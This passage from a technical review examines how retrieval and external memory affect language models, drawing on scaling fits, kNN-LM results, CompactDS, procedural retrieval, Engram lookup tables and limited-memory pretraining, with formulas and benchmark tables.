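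A frozen embedding model found five passages of up to 900 tokens each, which went before the question in the model's input. The models had no special layers for retrieval. The tests covered nine benchmarks, made up of Natural Questions and SimpleQA, four sets of science questions (SciQ, OpenBookQA and the easy and challenge versions of ARC), and three that the researchers class as reasoning (HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA). StrategyQA's questions require unstated steps, as in "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

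Their main measure is the perplexity of the correct answer, averaged over its characters. They fitted this formula to the results of each benchmark:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D / N) / 10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × R / 10⁹)

- L is the perplexity of the correct answer, so lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens.
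- P(N, D) is the perplexity without retrieval.
- C sets the size of the retrieval gain for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 training tokens per parameter.
- δ (delta) shows how the gain changes with model size. If it is positive, smaller models gain more.
- ζ (zeta) shows how the gain changes with training. If it is positive, models with fewer training tokens per parameter gain more.
- η (eta) controls how quickly the gain grows with the datastore.

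The part without retrieval has its own formula:

P(N, D) = A × (N / 10⁹)^(−α) + B × (D / 10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

A and α describe the benefit of more parameters, B and β describe the benefit of more training text, and L₀ is the perplexity that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

Singh and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model size and training that they had left out of the fit. The average error was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a version with the same gain for every model and 9.2% for one with no retrieval term. Letting the gain vary with size reduced the error more than letting it vary with training. The error was about the same when they left a whole model size out of the fit, except for the 30-million-parameter model, where it was 33%.

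### A worked case

For Natural Questions, C is 0.01321, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 10 training tokens per parameter and a datastore of 1 billion tokens, the terms for size and training both equal 1. The fitted η is 1 million, so the last term is log(1,000,001), or 13.8. The gain is therefore 0.01321 × 13.8 = 0.18 units of perplexity.

For a model with 100 million parameters and the same 10 training tokens per parameter, the size term is 0.1^(−0.604) = 4.0. The gain rises to 0.73, four times that of the larger model.

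If the smaller model instead trains on the same text as the larger one, it has 100 tokens per parameter. The training term is then 10^(−0.258), or 0.55, and the gain is 0.40, only 2.2 times that of the larger model. The RETRO replications used the same training text for every model size, so they should show a weaker effect of size than a comparison at equal tokens per parameter.

The table gives the same calculation for every benchmark. A factor above 1 means the 100-million-parameter model has a larger perplexity gain than the 1-billion-parameter model.

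| Benchmark | Group | C × 1,000 | Factor at equal tokens per parameter | Factor at equal training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Science or open questions | 13.21 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| SimpleQA | Science or open questions | 10.07 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| SciQ | Science or open questions | 11.50 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Science or open questions | 4.60 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | Science or open questions | 12.59 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
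| ARC Challenge | Science or open questions | 8.24 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 0.13 | 19.7 | 10.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Reasoning | 27.33 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 72.10 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

At equal tokens per parameter, the smaller model gains more on seven of the nine benchmarks, including all six with science or open questions. This supports the idea that small models benefit more from retrieval because they have stored less information.

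HellaSwag's C is about a hundredth of the value for Natural Questions, so retrieval hardly changed the probability that the billion-parameter model gave to the correct endings. This fits the label "reasoning" better than the 2023 label "knowledge-intensive". The gain increases most steeply on HellaSwag as models get smaller, but at 100 million parameters it is still only a twentieth of the gain on Natural Questions. This steep increase is also uncertain, because the gain at a billion parameters is about 0.1% of the total perplexity, far less than the formula's average error of 1.8% on HellaSwag. The steep exponent therefore probably depends on the results for the smallest models.

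The other two reasoning benchmarks fit the hypothesis less well. Their C values are large partly because C is measured in units of perplexity, and the fitted minimum perplexity is about 7.6 on StrategyQA, compared with about 1.3 on Natural Questions. As a share of that minimum, however, the billion-parameter model's gain is about 13% on StrategyQA, 17% on CommonsenseQA and 14% on Natural Questions. Retrieval made the correct answers to these reasoning questions more probable by about as much as it did for plain factual ones. The reasoning label is also uncertain for CommonsenseQA, which Singh and colleagues elsewhere give as an example of a knowledge-intensive task.

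### More probable answers, but no more correct ones

Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the error rate on the six multiple-choice benchmarks that gave stable results. On all six, larger models and those with more training gained more accuracy from retrieval. This is the opposite of what they found for perplexity on every benchmark except CommonsenseQA, where larger models gained more by both measures. Ten times as many training tokens per parameter multiplied the accuracy gain by about 3 on ARC Easy and by about 8 on HellaSwag.

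A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. A question has two possible answers, each a single token. Retrieved text on the right subject makes both answers more probable because both fit the subject.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Right answer's share of the two | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no retrieval | 0.01 | 0.04 | 20% | Wrong |
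| Small, with retrieval | 0.04 | 0.14 | 22% | Wrong |
| Large, no retrieval | 0.20 | 0.22 | 48% | Wrong |
| Large, with retrieval | 0.26 | 0.18 | 59% | Right |

Retrieval makes the right answer four times as probable for the small model, lowering the answer's perplexity from 100 to 25, but only 1.3 times as probable for the large model, lowering it from 5 to 3.8. Yet only the large model switches to the right answer. If 10% of questions were like this one, retrieval would add 10 points to the large model's accuracy and nothing to the small model's.

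To find where the reversal begins, Singh and colleagues used an intermediate measure, the Brier loss. It compares the right answer with its rivals but does not depend on which one comes out on top:

Brier loss = Σⱼ (qⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here qⱼ is answer j's share of the total probability, and tⱼ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. In the example, the Brier loss falls by 0.07 for the small model and 0.21 for the large one. In the real results, the size and training effects had the same direction for this loss as for accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. The reversal therefore appears once the measure takes the wrong answers into account, and is not caused by counting only the top choice.

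This is a problem for the simple argument about missing facts. Retrieving a fact should make the right answer more likely relative to the wrong ones, whereas text on the right subject may make all of them more likely. Much of the smallest models' perplexity gain seems to come from this second effect. But the accuracy fits leave out Natural Questions and SimpleQA, because exact-match scores there barely changed, so nobody knows whether the reversal would appear on direct factual questions, where the argument should apply best.

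The accuracy result also conflicts with RETRO's scores on HellaSwag, where the gain shrank as the model grew and then became a loss. A likely reason is that RETRO learns to use retrieved neighbours throughout its training, even at 148 million parameters, while the models of Singh and colleagues received retrieved passages only in the prompt at test time. Larger models may handle a long and unfamiliar prompt better.

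### Datastore size and text the model has already seen

Singh and colleagues found that a datastore with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest perplexity gain they observed, although they tested datastores up to 20 times that size. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, report continued improvement as the datastore grew to 1.4 trillion tokens, with no obvious saturation.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The fitted gain grows with the logarithm of datastore size, so each doubling adds the same small amount. In the worked case, going from 1 billion to 2 billion datastore tokens increases the gain by about 5%. Shao and colleagues also plot their scores against a logarithmic scale, so steady growth on their plots means that each further equal improvement requires multiplying the datastore. Their largest datastore was about 70 times the size of the largest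 in the 2026 study, and it included Wikipedia and books as well as web pages.

A datastore's contents can matter more than its size. Shao and colleagues tested Llama 2 with a copy of Wikipedia and with a full datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. On Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, the model scored 34.6 with either. On TriviaQA, whose questions have more varied sources, it scored 72.6 with Wikipedia and 77.0 with the full datastore.

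In the study by Singh and colleagues, a datastore made from the model's own training text kept 72 to 92% of the perplexity gain. The extra benefit of new text was largest for models with little training and came close to zero as training increased. This is surprising, because a thoroughly trained model should already have absorbed its training text and have most to gain from new text. One explanation is that both datastores are samples of the same web, so after enough training the model has already seen most of the facts in the "new" text. By then it would mainly lack reliable access to facts it has already seen.

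They also asked how much pretraining each datastore token could replace. On Natural Questions, one datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens for models trained on about 1 token per parameter, 2.7 at about 10 and 13.6 at about 100. The number rises because further training helps less and less, much as extra parameters did in the RETRO comparison. The gain from retrieval shrinks over the same range.

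The exchange rate is measured in text, not computation. The embedding model has 8 billion parameters, far more than any of the language models. For the 30-million-parameter model, embedding its largest datastore took about 12 times as much computation as its longest training run. For the 3-billion-parameter model, embedding took about a quarter as much computation as its longest training run.

### When the passage contains the answer

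Retrieval can help a small model that lacks many facts only if the model uses the passages that supply them. Pandey tested this by choosing passages that contained the answer, so that poor search could not cause a failure. The four main models were SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, all compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. Of these questions, 756 had a suitable passage in a sample of Wikipedia.

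For each model, Pandey separated the questions it answered correctly without retrieval from the rest. The last column of the table shows the net gain, calculated with the formula.

| Parameters | Correct without a passage | Corrected, as a share of the rest | Spoiled, as a share of those correct | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% (11 questions) | −1.3 |
| 1.5B | 9.0% | 10.0% | 57.0% | +4.0 |
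| 3B | 13.6% | 12.8% | 45.6% | +4.9 |
| 7B | 18.5% | 14.6% | 41.6% | +4.2 |

The smallest model was missing by far the most facts but gained nothing. Larger models corrected a larger share of their errors and lost fewer of their correct answers, but they also had fewer errors to correct. The net gain rose with model size and then levelled off. Every model scored between 1.3 and 3 points lower with passages from an ordinary search than with no passages. That search covered only about 2% of Wikipedia and put an answer among the top five passages for 16% of the questions, so this result is weak evidence about systems with a good datastore.

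The true failure rates are probably lower than reported, because a passage qualified if it contained the answer's wording, even if it didn't support the answer. For example, a passage could mention Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying that he wrote *The Phantom of the Opera*, and declining to answer would then be reasonable. Such refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures. Pandey checked for this problem by removing the 15% of passages with the lowest relevance scores. The results changed by at most one point, but the remaining passages could have the same flaw.

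Exact match is also a strict measure. One model replied that the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889, and got no credit because the reference answer was "1889". Accepting answers like this would raise the largest model's rate of corrected errors from 14.6% to about 21%. It might also reduce the apparent harm, since a model given a passage is more likely to answer in a sentence, even when it would have given the right word without the passage.

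Other studies found that small models can use retrieved text. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters did so on PopQA with 15 worked examples in the prompt, and the Pythia models did so on TriviaQA with 5. These examples show what kind of answer to give. Pandey describes only instructions, with no worked examples, and tried three wordings with the 3-billion-parameter model. With all three, the model still scored lower than it did without retrieval, even when the prompt allowed it to ignore the passage. Small models seem able to extract a simple fact when the format is clear, but easily make mistakes when it isn't.

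### Reading a shrinking accuracy gain

Gains in accuracy often do shrink as models grow, and it is tempting to conclude that the larger models had already stored the facts. A simpler reason is that they make fewer errors of any kind, so there is less for retrieval to correct. Dividing the gain by the baseline's error rate removes this effect:

share of errors removed = (accuracy with retrieval − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

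In Fang and colleagues' MMLU results, the gain from retrieval fell from 11.9 points at 6.4 billion parameters to 5.6 points at 77.8 billion. Retrieval removed 23 to 24% of the errors at all five model sizes, so the gain shrank only because larger models made fewer errors without retrieval. We would expect this pattern if every error were a missing fact and the search found about a quarter of them, but also if retrieval corrected a quarter of the errors for some other reason.

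For RETRO on HellaSwag, the shares are 7%, 5%, 5% and −6% from the smallest size to the largest, so the gain declines little over the first three sizes and then turns negative. Stored knowledge can make retrieval unnecessary and reduce the gain to zero, but it cannot by itself make the gain negative. The largest RETRO model must therefore have got some items wrong that its baseline got right, either because the neighbours were misleading or because its training left it slightly worse at the task. It still predicted ordinary text better than its baseline, with a perplexity of 6.72 against 7.86, so its neighbours were still of some use.

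A gain that grows with model size is no easier to interpret. In results from Singh and colleagues and from Pandey, small models gained little accuracy from retrieval, although they lacked the most facts, because they could not use the retrieved text to choose correct answers. The accuracy gain may therefore rise with size as models get better at using the passages, then fall once they can answer most questions without them. The size at which it starts to fall would depend on the task, the prompt and whether the model had trained with retrieval.

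Results on individual questions would be stronger evidence. If stored facts explain the decline, the questions a large model answers alone should be the ones a smaller model answers only with retrieval, and the gain should persist on facts that are rare in the training text. Mallen and colleagues come closest to this test, and their results on popular and obscure subjects support the explanation for short factual questions. Wang and colleagues published only total scores for HellaSwag and BoolQ, so readers cannot check whether the explanation also holds for those benchmarks.

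## Whether external memory helps tasks that need no extra facts

The missing-fact hypothesis also predicts that retrieval will do little for knowledge-light tasks. If the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, a retrieved passage adds nothing useful and may distract the model or make a wrong answer more probable. RETRO's results on PIQA and WinoGrande fit this prediction, with no clear gain at any size and small losses at the largest. But studies of other kinds of external memory report sizeable gains on mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

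### How nearest-neighbour models blend predictions

Much of the evidence for the prediction comes from nearest-neighbour language models (kNN-LMs), which look up single tokens that followed similar text. Khandelwal and colleagues turn the distances of these neighbours into probabilities with this formula:

p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours whose token is y / Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours

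Here dᵢ is the squared distance of neighbour i. The final mixture gives these probabilities a weight of λ and the model's own 1 − λ.

The example below uses the question "Which supermarket chain is the largest in the UK?" The correct answer is Tesco. The numbers are invented, each name counts as one token, and λ is 0.2.

| Token | Squared distance | exp(−d) | p_kNN | Model alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
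| Asda | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.32 | 0.389 |
| Tesco | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.40 | 0.369 |
| Morrisons | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.05 | 0.058 |

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) includes a question that a kNN-LM wrongly answered with Asda. The language model alone would answer Tesco, but mixing its predictions with those from retrieved neighbours favours Asda, because Asda's neighbour is closest. One neighbour was a news report that used the words "supermarket giant" just before naming Asda.

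On average, though, retrieved neighbours make text easier to predict. Using its own training text as the datastore lowered the perplexity of Khandelwal and colleagues' model on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with 3 billion in its datastore, reached 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The neighbours helped most with rare patterns, such as facts, names and near-copies of training sentences.

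### Task scores with nearest neighbours

Geng and colleagues tested whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. They added nearest-neighbour retrieval to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two datastores. One, called Wiki, held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other kind.

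"Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning" reports that kNN-LMs do well on "memory-intensive" tasks and badly on reasoning tasks. The memory-intensive tasks are judging whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and what a text is about. The prompt supplies the text for all of these, so they are knowledge-light in the sense used here, but the reasoning tasks include Natural Questions, which requires factual knowledge.

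The gains on the memory-intensive tasks are also small. Averaged over the nine datasets, the Wiki datastore moved Llama 2 from 71.4% to 71.8% and Llama 3 from 73.5% to 73.4%. The researchers count eight datasets as improved, but they use the kNN-LM's score from whichever datastore did better on each. Some of the gains seem accidental. Retrieving from mathematics textbooks raised Llama 2's score on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. In an example the researchers examined, the neighbours that corrected the answer were positive words from passages unrelated to the review.

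The table shows how the Wiki datastore changed scores on six of the reasoning tasks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −0.7 (23.2 → 22.5) | +0.4 (23.6 → 24.0) | 0.0 (20.6 → 20.6) |
| HotpotQA | −0.2 (22.7 → 22.5) | −0.7 (25.1 → 24.5) | −0.2 (21.0 → 20.8) |
| MMLU | −0.5 (39.2 → 38.7) | −0.4 (42.7 → 42.3) | −0.1 (41.9 → 41.8) |
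| HellaSwag | −0.8 (64.5 → 63.7) | −1.3 (66.0 → 64.7) | −0.9 (69.1 → 68.2) |
| WinoGrande | +1.0 (69.4 → 70.3) | 0.0 (74.0 → 74.0) | +0.5 (74.2 → 74.7) |
| GSM8K | −2.8 (14.8 → 12.1) | −1.4 (45.7 → 44.3) | +0.2 (36.3 → 36.5) |

HellaSwag scores fell for all three models and WinoGrande scores did not fall for any, although most of the differences are within sampling error. This is the reverse of what would be expected from the 2023 labels, under which HellaSwag scores should improve and WinoGrande scores should not.

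Retrieval probably gave no gain on Natural Questions because the Wiki datastore lacked most of the answers. Only about 140 million of its tokens came from Wikipedia, roughly a twentieth of the English edition. To fix this, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the benchmarks' own training and test examples, which guaranteed that the correct answer was among the neighbours.

| Benchmark | Model alone | With the answer among the neighbours | Perplexity |
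|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 55.8 | 95.6 | 255.8 → 9.4 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 46.4 | 112.6 → 8.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 49.9 | 158.3 → 8.2 |

Even with perfect retrieval, the model scored below 50 on both sets of open questions. Geng and colleagues conclude that poor search cannot fully explain the failures in reasoning. But difficulty with multi-step reasoning cannot be the whole explanation either, because scores improved as much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, as on Natural Questions, where most questions don't.

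Even when every neighbour has the correct token, the mixing step can still favour a wrong one. If the neighbours' weight, λ, is 0.2, the model's own probabilities make up 80% of the mixture, so a wrong token wins if the model's probability for it is more than 0.25 above that of the correct token.

A kNN-LM also cannot combine information from its neighbours. For a HotpotQA question about an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*, the neighbours came only from passages about *Stargate SG-1*, and the system answered Michael Shanks instead of Don S. Davis. A model with both passages in its prompt could compare the two casts, but a kNN-LM receives only candidates for the next token. These results are strong evidence about kNN-LMs but much weaker evidence about systems that put retrieved text in the prompt.

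### Methods and worked solutions

Retrieved text can also help with reasoning by showing how to solve a similar problem. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a datastore called CompactDS to test this. Its 380 billion words come from filtered web pages, mathematics sites, academic papers, educational texts, question-and-answer forums and other sources. For each question, the system puts the ten best passages in an ordinary model's prompt.

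The test benchmarks were MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA, graduate-level science questions that people find hard to answer even with a web search. The table shows the changes in accuracy for two Llama models.

| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | +13.3 (39.8 → 53.1) | +7.6 (57.8 → 65.4) |
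| MATH | +9.0 (46.9 → 55.9) | +4.7 (72.3 → 77.0) |
| GPQA physics | +2.7 (26.7 → 29.4) | −2.2 (64.2 → 62.0) |
| GPQA biology | 0.0 (47.4 → 47.4) | −5.1 (78.2 → 73.1) |
| GPQA chemistry | +3.3 (25.7 → 29.0) | −5.4 (50.8 → 45.4) |

The gains on MMLU Pro and MATH exceed their sampling margins of about 4 and 5 points, except for the larger model's gain on MATH, which is about equal to its margin. No difference on GPQA exceeds its margin. With retrieval, the larger model scored lower in every GPQA subject, contrary to the abstract's claim of consistent improvements on all benchmarks at both sizes. On MATH, retrieval removed 17% of the errors at both sizes, so the larger model gained less only because it made fewer errors to begin with.

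The smaller model's score on MATH depended on the type of text retrieved. It scored 52.7% with three passages from the mathematics sources alone, but 46.1% with three from a standard copy of Wikipedia, slightly below its score without retrieval. An encyclopedia contains many mathematical facts but few worked problems.

One GPQA item shows how a worked problem can help. It asks for the ratio of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state to those in the ground state, in the atmosphere of Sirius, at about 10,000 K. A first search found a passage about the temperature and radius of Sirius B, which was no use. Reranking with a stronger encoder found a forum thread in which a student solves the same problem for the first excited state at 8,000 K. The thread gives the formula

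N₁ / N₀ = exp(−(E₁ − E₀) / kT)

where E₁ − E₀ is the energy difference between the states, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. For the second excited state the difference is 12.1 electronvolts, and kT at 10,000 K is 0.862 electronvolts. The ratio is therefore exp(−14.0), or about 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is the correct option.

A formula that a problem requires but the prompt doesn't supply is itself a missing fact. GPQA and MMLU Pro require specialist knowledge as well as a lot of reasoning, so gains on them don't contradict the hypothesis that retrieval helps only by supplying missing facts. MATH is a better test because its problems are closer to self-contained, but a retrieved solution might still supply a theorem that the model wouldn't have produced on its own.

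### Leaked test questions

The gains could also come from copies of the test questions in the datastore. Lyu and colleagues removed every paragraph whose Jaccard similarity to a test question was above 70%. Jaccard similarity here is the number of 13-word sequences that the two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Across eight of the sources, the filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU and MMLU Pro but raised them on GPQA and MATH.

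However, this filter can miss a question printed together with its solution. Suppose a paragraph contains a 50-word question followed by a 100-word solution. The question has 38 sequences of 13 words and the whole paragraph has 138, so the similarity is only 38/138, or 28%, and the paragraph stays in the datastore.

When the researchers replaced CompactDS with Google Search, they used a much stricter rule, removing any paragraph that shared even one 13-word sequence with the question. On MMLU Pro, the smaller Llama model scored 39.8% without retrieval, 46.4% with unfiltered search results and 42.8% with filtered ones, so filtering eliminated more than half of the gain. The rule may also have removed some legitimate passages, but the result suggests that leaked questions could account for part of the larger gain from CompactDS.

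### Documents and procedures for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, seem to benefit less from ordinary documents. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. When the largest model was given documents retrieved from CompactDS, its score fell from 78.9% to 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 66.9% to 60.2% on the hardest GPQA questions.

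Lyu and colleagues had reported the opposite for another 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ, whose score on the same GPQA questions rose from 58.1% to 63.1% with CompactDS. The two studies used different models and search methods, and neither explains the disagreement.

Wu and colleagues built a datastore of procedures instead of documents. They split existing solutions into smaller questions and paired each with a short description of how to solve it, producing 32 million pairs. The reasoning model first writes a search query for a similar, simpler problem. The system inserts a matching procedure into the chain of thought, and the model continues from there. The model makes several attempts with different procedures, and the system favours shorter attempts, on the theory that long ones indicate uncertainty.

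Favouring short attempts can raise scores without any retrieval, so the researchers also tested it alone. These are averages over the three models and six benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 50.0% |
| Documents from CompactDS | 43.7% |
| Documents from Google | 51.1% |
| No retrieval, favouring short attempts | 53.3% |
| Procedures, favouring short attempts | 58.0% |

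Choosing short attempts accounts for 3.3 points of the 8-point improvement over no retrieval, and adding the procedures accounts for the other 4.7. The solutions used to build the datastore cover the same fields as the tests. The publishers of those solutions had removed known test questions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of overfitting to the benchmarks remains.

In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that retrieving even unedited chains of thought can improve a model's answers. They collected a Gemini model's reasoning on 59,000 problems, cut it into 512-token pieces and put the three that best matched each question in the prompt. On the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, GPT-5 rose from 86.7% to 91.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 53.3% to 80.0%. Randomly chosen web passages improved neither score, so the extra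 text had to be relevant. On GPQA's hardest questions, retrieving from the same pieces added only 1 to 2 points.

The AIME problems are newer than the collections that supplied the 59,000 problems, which makes leakage less likely than for MATH. GPT-5's gain is only three problems, but Gemini's is 16. Part of Gemini's gain may have little to do with knowledge. On one problem, all eight of its attempts without retrieval broke off in mid-sentence, and the test limited each answer to 16,000 tokens. Seven of eight attempts succeeded with rewritten traces that warned of likely mistakes. The retrieved reasoning may have helped Gemini finish within the limit as well as choose a better approach.

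### A lookup table inside the network

Memory could also help with reasoning indirectly, by taking over routine work and freeing more of the network for other things. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University tested this idea with Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram is a large table of vectors inside the network rather than a system that retrieves text, and training adjusts the vectors along with the other parameters.

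At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, and a fixed formula called a hash converts each sequence into row numbers in the table. Different sequences can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hashes for each length and joins the resulting vectors. From these it computes a key k and a value v, and a gate determines how much of the value to use:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

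Here h is the network's current vector for the position, d is the number of entries in it, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engram rescales h and k to a standard size before computing α. The module then adds a lightly processed version of αv to the network's vector. If the looked-up vector doesn't suit the context, α is close to 0. In examples, α was high at the ends of names and stock phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

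The comparison model was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks (experts) and uses only a few for each token. To make room for a table with 5.7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens, so they were more closely matched than the models in the RETRO comparison.

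| Benchmark | Main requirement | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science and reasoning | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
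| MATH | Mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| PIQA | Practical common sense | 71.9 | 73.5 | +1.6 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 71.8 | 72.7 | +0.9 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense and language | 67.6 | 67.8 | +0.2 |

Scores on the two tests that most directly measure factual knowledge rose less than scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The gains on PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande are within sampling error, and each model had only one training run. A model with a table more than three times as large, which also had 13 billion more parameters, raised PIQA to 76.5% but reached only 68.1% on WinoGrande. Another lookup design, *Lngram* (2026), raised HellaSwag by 0.84 points and MMLU by 1.30 in its longer training run.

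Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the table doing some of the work that a network's early layers normally do, which leaves more layers for the rest of the problem. In an earlier study they cite, a language model given the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented "Wales" as a country in its first two layers, as part of a title in the fourth and fifth, and as Diana herself only in the sixth. A table can supply something like that last representation in one step.

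Two findings suggest that Engram acts like a deeper network. Predictions computed directly from its early layers were closer to its final predictions than the comparison model's early predictions were to its own final ones. Engram's fifth layer also resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the comparison model. However, this resemblance was measured at the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should have its greatest effect. It doesn't show that Engram gains as many effective layers on a logic puzzle, or that extra effective layers caused its gains.

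Turning off the table in the trained model cut scores on factual tests to between 29% and 44% of their former level, but reduced reading comprehension scores only to between 81% and 93%. The network evidently relied on the table for facts, even though adding it had raised factual scores only slightly. This supports the idea that the table does work the rest of the network would otherwise do. The test may overstate the effect of removing the table, because the model had never trained without it.

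### How far the table bears on text retrieval

Engram's gains show that a learned memory can improve reasoning, but they don't show that retrieved passages would do the same. Engram's table gets its contents from training, so users can't add documents to it as they can to a datastore. Its keys are exact sequences of two or three tokens, so it can't find a passage that expresses the same idea in other words. *NGM* (2026), which describes another lookup module, also puts Engram in a different category from RETRO and nearest-neighbour models.

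An older result shows how much the choice of key matters. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed their model's predictions with those of an n-gram model, which predicts a token from the few tokens before it, perplexity fell by only about 0.2. Using nearest neighbours found by vector similarity instead lowered it by 1.9. Engram gains much more from short sequences because the rest of the network learns to use its vectors.

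RETRO also seems poorly placed to free capacity in the same way. In a 12-layer test model, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2 and became less useful at deeper layers. The smallest RETRO model also has 12 layers, but retrieved text first enters at layer 6, after the early layers have run. With retrieval turned off, DeepMind's RETRO still predicted ordinary text about as well as its baseline, so its weights apparently held most of what an ordinary model learns.

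## Pretraining designs that move facts out of the weights

RETRO retrieves neighbours for every chunk, and its training loss covers every token of the document. If the text mentions a date that the neighbours lack, training adjusts the weights to make that date more probable, so RETRO still memorises facts that its datastore holds. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 aim to reduce this. Their training text contains a lookup wherever the next words depend on a fact, and the loss excludes the returned text. With lookups available, the models do much better on factual questions than ordinary models of the same size. They score about the same or slightly lower on general language and commonsense benchmarks.

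### Looking up a fact during training

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, store each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. For Napoleon's birthday, the training text reads: "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769." The date appears once as the database's reply and again in the original sentence. The loss is

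L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for the reply and the marker that closes it, and 1 for every other token. The model learns to write the request ("Napoleon, Birth Date") and to continue the sentence once the date is in view. Without the mask, training would also push the model to predict the reply from the request alone, which means memorising the fact.

RETRO's loss also leaves out the retrieved text, because neighbours go through a separate encoder. A limited-memory language model (LMLM) is new mainly in where the retrieved text appears and what it contains. The model receives the exact fact just before the words that depend on it, so its weights have little left to learn about that fact.

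An earlier version of *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) explains that common knowledge, such as the fact that people have mothers and birthplaces, should stay in the weights because it is useful in many contexts. Specific knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon's mother was called Letizia, helps with almost nothing else.

To prepare the text, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. They filtered these examples and used them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting database holds 54.6 million facts. Searches compare the model's request with the stored entries by embedding, so "Birthday" can match "Birth Date".

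An LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 50.8% on questions about PopQA's least popular subjects, compared with 22.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same Wikipedia text and 29.2% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On FactScore, which measures the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, the LMLM scored 31.9%, the ordinary model 14.0% and Llama 2 34.0%.

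Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of facts they moved to the database, starting with the facts that a lookup made much easier to predict. Perplexity and FactScore improved as the share rose from 0 to 100%, and general language scores held steady.

### A hidden state as the query

Many facts do not fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, so *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) stores short spans of free text instead. Its Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for an LMLM rebuilt on the same corpus.

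Co-LMLM queries its database with a vector instead of words. When the model generates a special fact marker, the system takes the last layer's vector at that position and searches for the most similar key in the database. It inserts the text stored under that key, closes the span with another marker, and lets the model continue. The model usually then repeats the fact in its own sentence.

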